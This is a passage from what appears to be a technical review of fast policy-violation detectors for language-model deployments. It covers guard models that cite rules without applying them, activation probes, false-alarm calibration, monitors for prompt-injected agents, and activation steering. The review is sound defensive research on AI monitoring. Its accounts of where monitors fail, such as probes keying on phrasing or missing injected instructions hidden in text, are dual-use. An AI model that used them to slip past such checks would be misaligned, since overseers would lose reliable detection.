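The reasoning judge's score of 74% shows that the test is solvable. But Sadhu and colleagues ran this judge on only 40 of the 200 groups, with one prompt, and the 95% confidence interval for the score runs from 59% to 85%. The reasoning judge also used more compute than the judge that answered immediately.

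To get the bank example right, a detector has to identify the type of account, find the limit for that type, and compare it with the balance. A detector that fails at this might still handle "give no legal advice", which needs no arithmetic.

### A guard that cites the right clause

Latent Policy Guard was the most promising fast detector in the comparison because its developers built it to apply whatever policy it receives. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) starts from the observation that reasoning about a policy in words is slow. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model that reasoned this way took 8.4 seconds per case, while the guard, which is the same size, averages 0.75 seconds.

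The guard saves time by replacing most of the written reasoning with ten "latent tokens". A language model normally takes each word it picks as its next input, but at these steps the guard takes a transformed copy of its own hidden state instead. Four of the steps are for the user's intent and six are for the relevant clauses. The guard then writes a short verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3".

To train the guard, Li and colleagues had a larger model write out the reasoning for each case and fine-tuned a teacher model to produce such reasoning. They then trained the guard to match the teacher's hidden states at the point where the verdict begins. The guard also had to reconstruct a summary of the reasoning from the latent tokens.

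Other guards had already shown rule blindness. Deleting the only rule that a case violated made "safe" the correct verdict, but DynaGuard, an eight-billion-parameter model trained specifically to enforce policies, changed its verdict in only 36% of cases. An ordinary Qwen model with half as many parameters did so in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned first. Just reordering the list of policies lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

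Sadhu and colleagues gave Latent Policy Guard a harder version of this test. They took 200 violations from the crossed cases and added four irrelevant policies to each. The guard flagged 182 of them. Deleting the violated rule changed the verdict in 44.5% of those 182 cases. Replacing the rule with a counterpart that permitted the same conduct changed the verdict in only 7.1% (13 cases), so the guard still flagged at least 169 of the 200 cases after they had become compliant.

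Yet when the guard flagged a violation, it gave the correct position of the violated rule in the list 91 to 95% of the time. One explanation is that it picks the rule closest in subject to the case, and separately classifies whether the case sounds bad. That would also explain why deleting the rule had more effect than reversing it, since a reversed rule is still about the same subject. An auditor should therefore not treat a correct citation as evidence that the guard applied the rule.

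Other developers have tried to fix this through training. *SingGuard* (2026) warns that putting a new policy in a guard's prompt may not change its judgment. It therefore trains the guard on the same content under several policies, recalculating the label whenever a policy change widens a rule, adds an exemption or alters what counts as evidence. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies the same idea to images, and measures whether the verdict changes correctly when the policy changes but the image stays the same. Sadhu and colleagues tested neither guard on the crossed cases.

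### Harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic

A similar problem arises without a written rule. A security analyst who examines malware during an incident uses much of the same vocabulary as a criminal who wants to deploy it, so a detector that recognises only the topic has to block both or allow both.

Schwarz tested this with 450 pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair share a topic and are similar in form, but one asks for something harmful and the other is legitimate work. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every one. The main set has 70 pairs.

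Schwarz fitted each probe on much broader data than the matched pairs, using 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, both standard collections. Schwarz set the threshold at the score that 95% of another 100 harmful requests exceeded, then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the matched pairs.

| Monitored model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Harmful requests caught | Legitimate requests blocked |
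|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 99% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.996 | 0.751 | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94% | 81% |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94% | 69% |

The broad test did not reveal this problem. Its harmless half was XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound alarming, such as "How to kill a Python process", and the probes blocked at most 1.2% of them. A deployer who had checked only XSTest would have put the probe into use and blocked most of its security analysts.

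The probes did pick up some of the difference within pairs, scoring the harmful request higher than its legitimate partner in 83 to 93% of them. But a deployer can't make that comparison, because real requests don't arrive with a partner. If the harmful and legitimate requests score 8 and 7 in one pair, and 5 and 4 in another, both pairs are in the right order, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request that scored 5 also blocks the legitimate one that scored 7. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the matched pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was still 23 to 33%.

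#### Training on matched pairs

Changing the training data helped far more. Probes trained on some of the matched pairs reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on the others, and 0.930 to 0.982 on two further sets of pairs not used in training. The hidden states evidently contain something that separates harmful requests from legitimate ones, but probes trained on the broad data hadn't learned to use it.

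Much of the distinction between the two kinds of request may lie in how the language models phrased them, since a bag-of-words classifier trained on the same pairs reached 0.955. The new probes' results therefore don't show that they detect what makes a request legitimate. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed the pairs and agreed with 94% of Schwarz's labels for single requests, but it rated the form of the requests as similar in only 72% of its assessments.

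Schwarz also tried a compromise that needs no matched training pairs. It used whitening and a related method, fitted on a reference collection of several thousand requests in 43 categories. With thresholds set on that collection, these probes caught 87 to 97% of the harmful requests in the main set and blocked 13 to 26% of the legitimate ones. On the other three sets, they blocked only 5 to 14% of legitimate requests but also caught fewer harmful ones, 56 to 91%.

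The text may not show whether a user has permission, just as it may not show an account's fraud-review status. Two people can send the same request to analyse a suspicious file when only one of them is allowed to handle it, so the company also has to check the user's identity and role.

### What the probes learn instead

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on last-token hidden states to separate harmful questions from ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same collections, but caught only between 0 and 43% of harmful requests from two other collections. One probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 99.4% to below 1%.

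They then had GPT-4o replace only the harmful part of each request, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes wrongly flagged between 63 and 92% of these harmless versions, depending on the model and dataset. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions without changing their content, the probes correctly accepted 83 to 100%. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of the questions in the harmful datasets. They had also learned particular words, and wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

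Schwarz's probes flagged almost none of the XSTest prompts, so a probe's reliance on alarming words must depend on how it is built. The two studies used different training sets, thresholds and ways of pooling tokens, and it isn't clear which caused the different results.

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning surface patterns is inherent to probing, because changing the layer or the type of classifier didn't help. Schwarz's results suggest that the training data is a more likely cause. If the harmful and harmless examples come from different collections, any classifier will learn the difference in style most easily. Matched pairs remove much of that difference, but not all.

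### Is the information there but unread?

One defence of probes is that the model represents the answer internally but the probe fails to find it. Wang and colleagues' own results support this for obvious harm. The same models were right 96.5 to 100% of the time when asked directly whether a request was harmful. But the question changes the hidden states, so a model may compute whether a request is harmful only when asked.

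David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, turn this into a method. They append a short instruction to the user's message, telling the model to classify the message as malicious or benign, and apply the probe at the end of that instruction. The system then discards the instruction, so the answer the user sees doesn't change. On datasets the probe wasn't trained on, this raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points for a Llama model and 3.2 for a Gemma model. The gain was only 0.6 points for a Qwen model, where the probe already scored close to the maximum.

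The criterion hardly mattered. Telling the Llama model to classify the message as "A" or "B", without explaining either label, raised the AUROC by 3.6 points. Naming the real criterion helped further only at strict thresholds, where the probe is allowed to flag at most 1% of harmless messages. So the instruction to classify seems to strengthen a signal that is already there. This is discouraging for deployers who hope the probe will enforce a new policy once they type it into the instruction, although David and Fomin didn't test company-specific rules.

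The evidence that the hidden states hold information the judge's answers don't reflect is weaker for the crossed cases. The eight-billion-parameter Llama judge scored 0.507 when it had to answer immediately, so it apparently hadn't worked out the answer by then. A probe refitted on the same model's hidden states scored 0.616, which suggests they contain at most a faint trace of the answer. The judge reached 0.849 only after writing out its reasoning. It may therefore compare the rule with the case mostly while writing, and a probe on the original text would then be too early to detect that comparison.

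Sadhu and colleagues found that the hidden states encode whether a rule is on the same topic as the case. A probe detected this with a score of 0.90, but sharing a topic had no bearing on whether the case broke the rule. They also tried to force a probe to use the rule by fitting it on examples in which only the rule varied and removing the direction associated with refusal. This probe scored 0.605, and deleting the rule still made no difference.

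#### Rules that the model has learned

Models can represent rule violations very well when they have learned the rule in training. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) studied a small transformer trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes on its hidden states accurately separated legal moves from illegal ones and distinguished three kinds of illegal move. Whether a move is legal depends on the position of the other pieces, so recognising suspicious moves would not be enough to do this.

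But the rules of Othello never change, and almost every prediction the model made in training depended on them, whereas a bank's limit for dormant accounts appears once, in a prompt, and may be different next month.

PVDetector falls somewhere in between. Its direction for the recipe assistant also worked well for the trip planner on one Qwen model, which is some evidence that the hidden states reflected how the request related to the policy. The assistant also had to use the policy to decide whether to answer. Sadhu and colleagues' probe scored a description of a case that the model didn't have to act on, which may partly explain why the probe did so much worse.

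Testing the same recipe and travel questions under both system prompts would help to show whether PVDetector applies the rule, because the correct verdict on each question would reverse when the prompt changed. PVDetector would pass only if it scored a question about trains as a violation for the recipe assistant and as compliant for the trip planner.

### Keeping the logic outside the network

GAVEL avoids part of the problem because its network detects concepts and ordinary code applies the rule. If the meal-kit company deletes its rule against legal advice, the code stops checking that rule and the alarms stop. Reversing a condition in the formula reverses its effect on the verdict, whatever the network has learned. Sadhu and colleagues cite GAVEL but did not test it.

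Detectors for individual concepts can have the same weakness. A detector for "recommends a course of action" might have learned to respond to imperative sentences, just as Wang and colleagues' probes responded to the phrasing of harmful questions. It would then miss "most tenants in your position go to court" and flag "preheat the oven". This weakness is easier to test for in concept detectors than in a detector for a whole policy, because an engineer can check one concept at a time on examples with varied phrasing.

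GAVEL would also need a separate check to apply the bank's rule. It could detect the type of account, but it couldn't check the balance against the limit, because concept detectors can't compare numbers.

### Which policies a fast detector can serve

A detector doesn't always need the written rule as an input. A probe trained to detect legal advice can work without it, because the rule was already used to label the training examples. Ignoring the written rule becomes a problem when one detector has to serve many customers with different policies, or when an engineer edits the policy and assumes that the detector's behaviour will change to match.

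What matters most, then, is what decides whether a case breaks the rule.

| Rule | What decides the verdict | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Give no legal advice | the kind of answer | a probe trained on close calls |
| Put an allergy warning on every nut recipe, and on no others | two recognisable facts together | two concept detectors and a formula |
| Don't help to deploy malware, but do help to analyse it | the requested action, and sometimes the user's role | a probe trained on matched pairs, plus a check of permissions |
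| Refund up to $50, or $200 for subscribers | a category and a number | a model that extracts the facts, and code that compares them |
| Delete data after ninety days unless a court case requires it | a condition and an exception | step-by-step reasoning |
| Give no refunds to accounts under fraud review | a fact outside the conversation | a database query |

Small differences in wording can move a rule from one row to another. *AdaGuard* (2026), which describes a guard that writes an analysis before its verdict, gives the example of an agent whose tool call fails. The agent has broken a rule against attempting the operation, but not a rule against completing it. A probe that recognises the operation could enforce the first rule fairly well, but would raise a false alarm under the second.

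Step-by-step reasoning is better suited to such rules but still unreliable. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading language models on 1,000 conversations, each paired with three versions of a policy. The models had to identify which rules each conversation broke. The simplest version contained independent rules. The next added exceptions and conditions that could reverse a verdict, and the hardest used invented terms so that the models couldn't rely on familiar ideas of safety. The best model, GPT-5.5, found the exact set of violated rules in 54.0% of the simplest cases, 35.3% of those with exceptions, and 12.9% of those with invented terms.

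This is a strict measure, since each policy has about twenty rules and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. A model that judged each of twenty rules correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all of them right only 54% of the time. Deciding whether to block a single action under one relevant rule should be easier. Still, the drop from 54.0% to 35.3% suggests that exceptions are difficult even for a model that can reason about them, so deployers should write few exceptions and enforce numerical limits in code where they can.

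A broad signal of suspicion is also useful for ranking. When Sadhu and colleagues used the Internal Compliance Score to choose the best of five candidate answers, the share of chosen answers that followed formatting instructions was 5.2 percentage points higher than with a random choice. The score gave no such benefit against an attacker who could optimise text against it.

A rule-blind probe is less useful for choosing which cases to send to a reasoning model for a slower check. Keeping data for a hundred days breaks a ninety-day limit but sounds like routine record-keeping, so the probe would probably score it as harmless and the case would never reach the reasoning model. For rules like this, the deployer should select cases by type, for example by sending every refund or every deletion request to the slower check.

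## How does a score become an alarm, and how many alarms are false?

Suppose an assistant has a million conversations and 0.1% of them break the deployer's policy. That makes 1,000 violations and 999,000 harmless conversations. A detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1% catches 800 of the violations but also flags 9,990 harmless conversations, so only about 7% of its alarms are right.

The share of alarms that are right is the detector's precision. If $\pi$ is the share of conversations that break the policy,

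$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Catching every violation (a TPR of 100%) would raise the precision only to 9%. For half the alarms to be correct with the TPR still at 80%, the FPR would have to fall to 0.08%.

Security engineers have long known about this problem. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) traces the warning to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on intrusion detection, and complains that the field still lacks a clear idea of how low the false-alarm rate has to be.

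A good probe today achieves about an 80% TPR at a 1% FPR. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small recurrent network on the hidden states of Beam, a large model from Reflection AI, to detect help with cyberattacks in long agent sessions. At the stricter of two settings, the network flagged 80.2% of harmful sessions and 0.98% of harmless ones. If one session in a thousand were harmful, about 92% of the alarms would be false.

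Test sets usually contain far too many violations to show how many alarms would be false in real use. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86% of the test samples. They also tested their own detectors, which read records of an agent's tool calls instead of its hidden states. One had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but it would raise twelve false alarms for every true one if 2% of sessions contained attacks. If 0.1% did, only 0.4% of its alarms would be correct.

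How much false alarms matter depends on what an alarm does. The detector in the first example flags about 1.1% of all conversations, which is few enough to pass to a more resource-intensive second check. But if every alarm blocks the conversation, the detector wrongly cuts off 9,990 customers.

### Why a good AUROC isn't enough

Two detectors can have the same AUROC and very different detection rates at a low FPR. Suppose detector A scores 80% of violations above every harmless case, and the scores of the other 20% are distributed like those of harmless cases. Its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Detector B scores 80% of harmless cases below every violation, and the scores of the other 20% are distributed like those of violations. Its AUROC is also 0.9.

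When the threshold is set for a 1% false positive rate, detector A catches 80% of violations. All of detector B's false alarms come from the confusing fifth of harmless cases, so 5% of that fifth scores above the threshold. Violations have the same score distribution as that fifth, so detector B catches only 5% of them.

Real detectors show the same effect to a lesser degree. Alfano and colleagues compared their probe with three language models acting as judges on 1,000 harmful cybersecurity requests and 750 harmless ones. The probe had the highest AUROC, 0.962, but all three judges did better over the range of FPRs below 10%. With thresholds meant to give an FPR of 1%, the probe caught 68% of harmful requests and flagged 2% of harmless ones, while one of the judges, GLM-5.3 Flash, caught 62% and flagged 0.27%. If one request in a thousand were harmful, about 3% of the probe's alarms would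 be for harmful requests, compared with 19% of the judge's. The judge's figure is based on only two false alarms.

The detector with the higher AUROC can perform worse at the threshold used. Gao retrained a monitor that predicts refusals, optimising only the part of the ROC curve with an FPR below 10%. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold for a 10% limit the TPR rose from 78% to 81% and the FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This was an exploratory result on test data that Gao had already seen, and a version tuned for a 5% limit did worse than the original. The LessWrong post *PSA* recommends reporting the TPR at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, which would show such differences.

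### Setting the threshold

To set a threshold, a deployer collects harmless cases that were not used in training, scores them, and sorts the scores. With 1,000 cases and a 5% limit on false alarms, it could flag anything that scores above the 51st highest, since 50 of the cases would then raise an alarm. But if the sample happens to contain unusually few high-scoring cases, the threshold will be too low and the false positive rate in use will exceed 5%.

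The deployer can limit this risk by collecting enough cases. Let $\alpha$ be the highest acceptable FPR, and let $t^*$ be the score that exactly a share $\alpha$ of all harmless cases exceed. Any threshold below $t^*$ breaks the limit. The strictest threshold a sample of $m$ cases can supply is its own highest score, and this falls below $t^*$ only if every case in the sample does. Each case does so with probability $1-\alpha$, so for independent cases the chance of a bad threshold is $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep that chance at or below $\delta$, the deployer needs

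$$(1-\alpha)^m \le \delta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

For a 5% limit with 95% confidence, both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are 0.05 and the right-hand side is 58.4, so the deployer needs at least 59 harmless cases. This number grows quickly as the limit gets lower.

| Highest acceptable FPR | Harmless cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
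| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The last row shows the meal-kit company's limit of one false alarm per thousand harmless replies. The company would need 2,995 harmless replies, each checked by someone, before it could set any threshold with this guarantee.

Collecting more than the minimum of 59 cases also lets the deployer set a lower threshold, which catches more violations. With 59 cases, the threshold has to be the highest score in the sample, which may be far above the scores of most violations. With 100 cases, the deployer can use the second highest score for the same 5% limit, and with 372 cases the twelfth highest.

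#### A weaker guarantee that needs fewer cases

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compare this kind of guarantee with one that holds only on average. Their monitor checks an answer repeatedly as the model writes it, and raises an alarm the first time the score crosses a fixed threshold. If $\hat R$ is the share of $n$ harmless calibration answers that a threshold would flag, the average guarantee requires

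$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

A deployer can calibrate a threshold for a 5% limit on the false positive rate with only 19 harmless answers, by setting it at their highest score so that it flags none of them. But the limit holds only on average over many possible calibration samples. With a single sample of 19, the true rate has a 38% chance ($0.95^{19}$) of exceeding 5%.

In experiments on maths problems and on conversations with people trying to provoke harmful answers, both methods kept false alarms within their limits. How many bad answers they caught depended on the score. The monitor caught nearly all harmful answers when it used a classifier trained on data from the same source as the test, but fewer than 80% when it used Llama Guard, a general guard model, on a different set of conversations. Schirmer and colleagues also tried using the probability the model gave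 to each token it wrote, which the model already computes. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, this score caught roughly half of the wrong maths answers, while a separate model trained to check the steps caught over 90%. They didn't test probes on hidden states, but the calibration works for any score.

A deployer can instead use the method to limit the share of missed violations, but it then has to accept however many false alarms result.

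Both guarantees assume that the harmless cases in use come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. This is often the weakest assumption.

### What counts as one case

Suppose the meal-kit company's assistant takes ten steps to process a refund, and a probe with a 5% FPR checks every step. If false alarms at different steps are independent, the chance of at least one during a harmless refund is

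$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{10} \approx 40\%$$

If each step has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, a twenty-step refund has a 64% chance of at least one. In practice the steps of one task resemble each other, so their false alarms tend to occur together. The rate per step therefore only narrows the rate for a ten-step refund to between 5%, if the false alarms always coincide, and 50%, if they never do.

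The company's staff have to deal with every interrupted refund, so it should set its false-alarm limit per refund. To do this, it can take the highest score from each harmless refund and use those scores to set the threshold. The minimum of 59 then applies to the number of refunds. A sample of 100 steps from ten refunds would not be enough, because it contains only ten independent cases.

Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds per session for this reason. At their looser setting, which aimed to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe flagged 94.1% of harmful sessions and 5.44% of harmless ones. Within the harmless sessions, it flagged only 0.80% of individual requests, actions and explanations. Reporting only the 0.80% would understate the disruption to harmless sessions by a factor of about seven.

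An alarm can also cover more than one task. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* describes a test that compares the hidden states of a batch of requests with those of attack-free traffic. The test is meant to catch attackers who send many variations of a prompt until one works, since each variation may look harmless by itself. A deployer would still have to find out which requests in the batch caused the alarm.

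### Four attempts to set a working alarm

Gao applied this procedure to monitors in four settings. Three were the prediction tasks described earlier, which involve high-stakes messages, refusals and AgentDojo's planted instructions. The fourth used ST-WebAgentBench, a set of tasks for agents that operate a website.

The table shows the monitors that combined hidden states with text. The calibration cases are all negatives, such as ordinary messages or requests that the model answered.

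| Setting | Calibration cases | AUROC | Detected and false alarms, 5% limit | Detected and false alarms, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | 69 | 0.957 | 64%, 0.7% | 74%, 2.3% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 72%, 2.4% | 78%, 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 3%, 0% | 58%, 20% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

Before looking at these results, Gao had required a detection rate of at least 80% at both limits. None of the monitors reached it.

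The high-stakes monitor had an AUROC of 0.957 but missed over a third of its targets when the false positive rate was limited to 5%. Some of these misses probably happened because there were only 69 calibration cases. The threshold had to be set at the highest of their scores, and the resulting false positive rate was 0.7%, well below the limit.

#### AgentDojo

Gao ran a seven-billion-parameter Qwen agent ten times on each AgentDojo case, because the outcome can differ between runs. A case counted as a false alarm if any safe run scored above the threshold, and as a detection if any unsafe run did. Seventy-five cases had at least one safe run, 38 had at least one unsafe run, and some had both.

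One monitor, which averaged the hidden states over the agent's whole input, separated unsafe attempts from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.922. But it detected none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% limit and four at the 10% limit. These results differ partly because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the detection rate counts cases. Each of the 100 calibration cases was given the highest score from its several attempts, and the threshold for the 5% limit was the second highest of those 100 scores. Two harmless cases with unusually high scores can therefore raise the threshold above the scores of all the unsafe cases.

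That monitor was secondary. The main monitors used the hidden state at the last token, and caught one or two of the 38 cases at the 5% limit. At the 10% limit they caught over half, but their false-alarm rates were 18.7% and 20%, about twice the limit. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a rate of 18.7% or more would have had a 0.17% probability, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The two sets used different user tasks, and the scores evidently weren't comparable between them. A detector that used only text also had a 20% false-alarm rate, so the problem isn't specific to hidden states.

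The number of attempts also mattered a lot. When Gao used only one of the ten attempts per case and recalibrated, the combined monitor's detection rate at the 10% limit ranged from 0 to 96%, depending on which attempt was used. It is hard to predict from such unstable results how well the monitor would work in another product.

#### Too few cases to set a threshold

On ST-WebAgentBench, the monitor checked the agent before every browser action. The test runs alone produced 2,237 checks, but many came from variations on the same task. For calibration, Gao had only 23 independent harmless tasks, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit, so the procedure set no threshold. Without a threshold, the monitor never raised an alarm, so its FPR was zero but it could not catch any violations either.

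#### What hidden states added

Hidden states improved detection in two of the four settings. The gains mentioned earlier were at the 5% limit, where detection rose by 26 percentage points for high-stakes messages (95% confidence interval 15 to 43) and 11 points for refusals. At the 10% limit, the gains shrank to 8 and 4 points, and only the interval for refusals excluded zero. The largest gain barely showed in the AUROC, which rose only from 0.940 to 0.957. About a fifth of the refusal test requests had also appeared in the training data, but the gain at the 5% limit was still 8 points on the remaining 762 requests.

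These results don't show that probes make bad alarms in general. Both agent tests used the same seven-billion-parameter model and the same layer. The AgentDojo test covered one kind of attack and had only 38 unsafe cases, short of the 40 Gao had planned for. Gao also didn't measure the consequences of false alarms, so a monitor that failed the 80% requirement could still be worth running in some products.

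### Which harmless cases

The false positive rate also depends on which harmless cases the researchers chose. Schwarz's probes, for example, flagged almost no safe prompts that sounded alarming, but blocked most legitimate requests on the same topics as harmful ones.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, found a similar problem in an agent that operates websites from screenshots. They placed banners with malicious instructions on some pages and trained a probe to tell these pages from clean ones. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.998. At a threshold that caught 95% of the malicious banners, it flagged only 0.5% of the clean pages. They then kept each banner's position, font and colour but changed its content.

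| Banner | AUROC against clean pages | AUROC of malicious banners against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled gibberish | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe couldn't tell an attack from gibberish, so it had mostly learned to detect a banner with text in it. Given the 0.718 result, it may also have picked up some of the meaning, but the study used only five harmless instructions. A deployer who set the threshold on clean pages would expect few false alarms but would probably get one for many of the cookie notices and special offers the agent came across. The study used one seven-billion-parameter model and 20 test sequences, and its labels recorded whether a banner was present, not whether the agent obeyed it.

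When the instructions were hidden in text that the agent read, the probe scored only 0.705 and 0.771. A classifier that used four numbers, including how much longer the input was than its clean version, scored 1.000. This classifier would be useless in practice because a real monitor has no clean version to compare with, but its score shows that a classifier can pass the test without detecting anything malicious.

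*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) later found the same weakness in AgentDojo. On the standard test, a classifier using only lengths and positions in the conversation reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, close to the probes' 0.97 to 1.00. When the harmless cases were copies of the attacks with only the injected text removed, the classifier's AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. The probes still had a median AUROC of 0.87 in applications they had seen in training and 0.90 in new ones, so they detect part of the injection itself.

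A detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, depends on which harmless sessions it is tested on. Abbasi and colleagues tested a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, which flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of harmless sessions written to resemble attacks. If 2% of sessions were attacks, 12% of its alarms would be correct if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 4% if they all resembled attacks.

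The cyberattack probe's false-alarm rate varied even more between sources. At the looser threshold, the probe flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions, 6.9% of harmless sessions from deployment data, and 19% of harmless sessions from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The 19% figure comes from a small sample and has a standard error of nearly nine percentage points. Still, if two deployers each had 10,000 harmless sessions a day, the same threshold would give one of them 56 false alarms and the other several hundred or more.

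## What happens after a violation is detected?

An alarm has no effect until the deployer attaches a response to it. The table lists the main responses for the meal-kit assistant, ordered by how much each interferes with the model's work.

| Response | What the customer sees | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Log the score | the normal answer | storage |
| Send the conversation to a reviewer | the normal answer | staff time, and some of the customer's privacy |
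| Stop generation | an answer that breaks off | a useful answer |
| Substitute a fixed reply | "I can only help with recipes and orders" | a useful answer |
| Choose another candidate answer | a different answer | extra computation |
| Change the hidden states | whatever the altered model writes | an unnecessary refusal, or garbled text |

Customers would rank these differently, since most of them would rather get a different answer than none.

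Even review takes a lot of time at scale. The detector in the earlier example flagged 10,790 of a million conversations. At two minutes each, reading them all would take about 360 hours, so a deployer would probably pass them to a second classifier first.

Stopping the model works well if the customer hasn't seen the text yet, but it is riskier with agents. If the meal-kit assistant has cancelled an order but not yet issued the refund, stopping it leaves the customer without the food or the money.

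### Choosing among several answers

A language model usually picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, so one request can produce different answers. The system can generate a few and show the one with the best score. Sadhu and colleagues selected answers this way with their compliance probe and beat random choice by 5.2 percentage points on formatting instructions. Without refitting, the same probe beat random choice by 11.5 points on regulatory advice in six domains, as judged by a language model.

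How much selection helps depends on how varied the candidates are. In a simpler test, each model gave five verdicts on each regulatory case and the probe chose one. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, a random choice would be right 54% of the time, the probe's choice 87% and a perfect choice 96%. With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the figures were 84%, 86% and 87%. The probe captured most of the possible gain in both cases, but that gain was only 3 percentage points for the more accurate Qwen model, compared with 42 for Llama.

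Generating five answers takes about five times as much compute as generating one, though the deployer can limit this by generating extra answers only after an alarm. The system also needs a fixed reply to use if all five answers break the rule.

### Adding a vector to the hidden states

Steering changes the answer while the model is writing it. The first step is to build a behaviour vector $v$, usually from contrasting examples of refusing and complying. For instance, a researcher can follow the request "Explain dark matter" with "Sorry, I can't" in one text and "Sure! Let me" in the other, record the hidden states for each opening, and take the difference between the averages. During generation, the system then adds this vector to the hidden state at one or more layers:

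$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. The later layers use $h'$ instead of $h$, and the model's weights stay the same.

Applying this to every input makes the model refuse harmless requests too. Suppose $v$ has length 1 and the model refuses whenever its state measures more than 5 along $v$. A plain request for a bomb recipe measures 6, so the model already refuses it. The same request disguised as fiction measures 2, and a question about killing a lobster humanely measures 1.8. With $\alpha$ = 3.5, the disguised request rises to 5.5 and the lobster question to 5.3, so the model refuses both. Adding 3.5 to every state has the same effect as lowering the refusal threshold from 5 to 1.5, and it gives the model no new information about which requests are harmful.

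Real models have no such sharp cut-off, but experiments show the same effect. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Andy Arditi and colleagues that adding a refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless questions, while subtracting it makes them answer harmful ones. The steering must be strong enough to have an effect but not so strong that the text becomes incoherent, and the strength needed varies by model. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), adding refusal directions increased refusals greatly in Llama models, moderately in Qwen models and less in Gemma models.

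### Conditional activation steering

The obvious remedy is to steer only when a detector fires. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, do this with a second vector, the condition vector $c$, which represents a type of request. Their method, known as CAST, computes

$$h' = h + f\big(\text{sim}(h, \text{proj}_c h)\big)\,\alpha v, \qquad \text{proj}_c h = \frac{c \cdot h}{c \cdot c}\,c$$

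Here $\text{proj}_c h$ is the part of the hidden state $h$ that lies along $c$, and sim is the cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths). The function $f$ is 1 if the similarity exceeds a threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise.

For example, if the hidden state $h$ is (3, 4) and the condition vector $c$ is (1, 0), the projection of $h$ onto $c$ is (3, 0), and the cosine similarity between $h$ and its projection is 9/(5 × 3) = 0.6. If the threshold $\theta$ is 0.5, the system adds the behaviour vector $v$, scaled by $\alpha$. With $v$ = (0, 1) and $\alpha$ = 2, the new state is (3, 6). A state of (1, 4) has a similarity of 0.24, which is below the threshold, so the system leaves it unchanged.

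The state (−3, 4) also has a similarity of 0.6, although it points the opposite way along $c$. The formula measures how much of a state lies along the line through $c$, in either direction. (In practice, Lee and colleagues first apply the tanh function to the projection, which makes no difference to these examples.)

For each condition, a search tests different layers, thresholds and whether to steer above or below the threshold, then keeps the combination with the best F1 score on the training data. For Hermes 2 Pro, the best combination was layer 7 with steering when the similarity is below 0.048, so the similarity can't be read simply as a measure of how harmful the request is. This rule makes sense if harmful states lie near zero along $c$ and harmless ones lie further out.

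#### Results on harmful and harmless prompts

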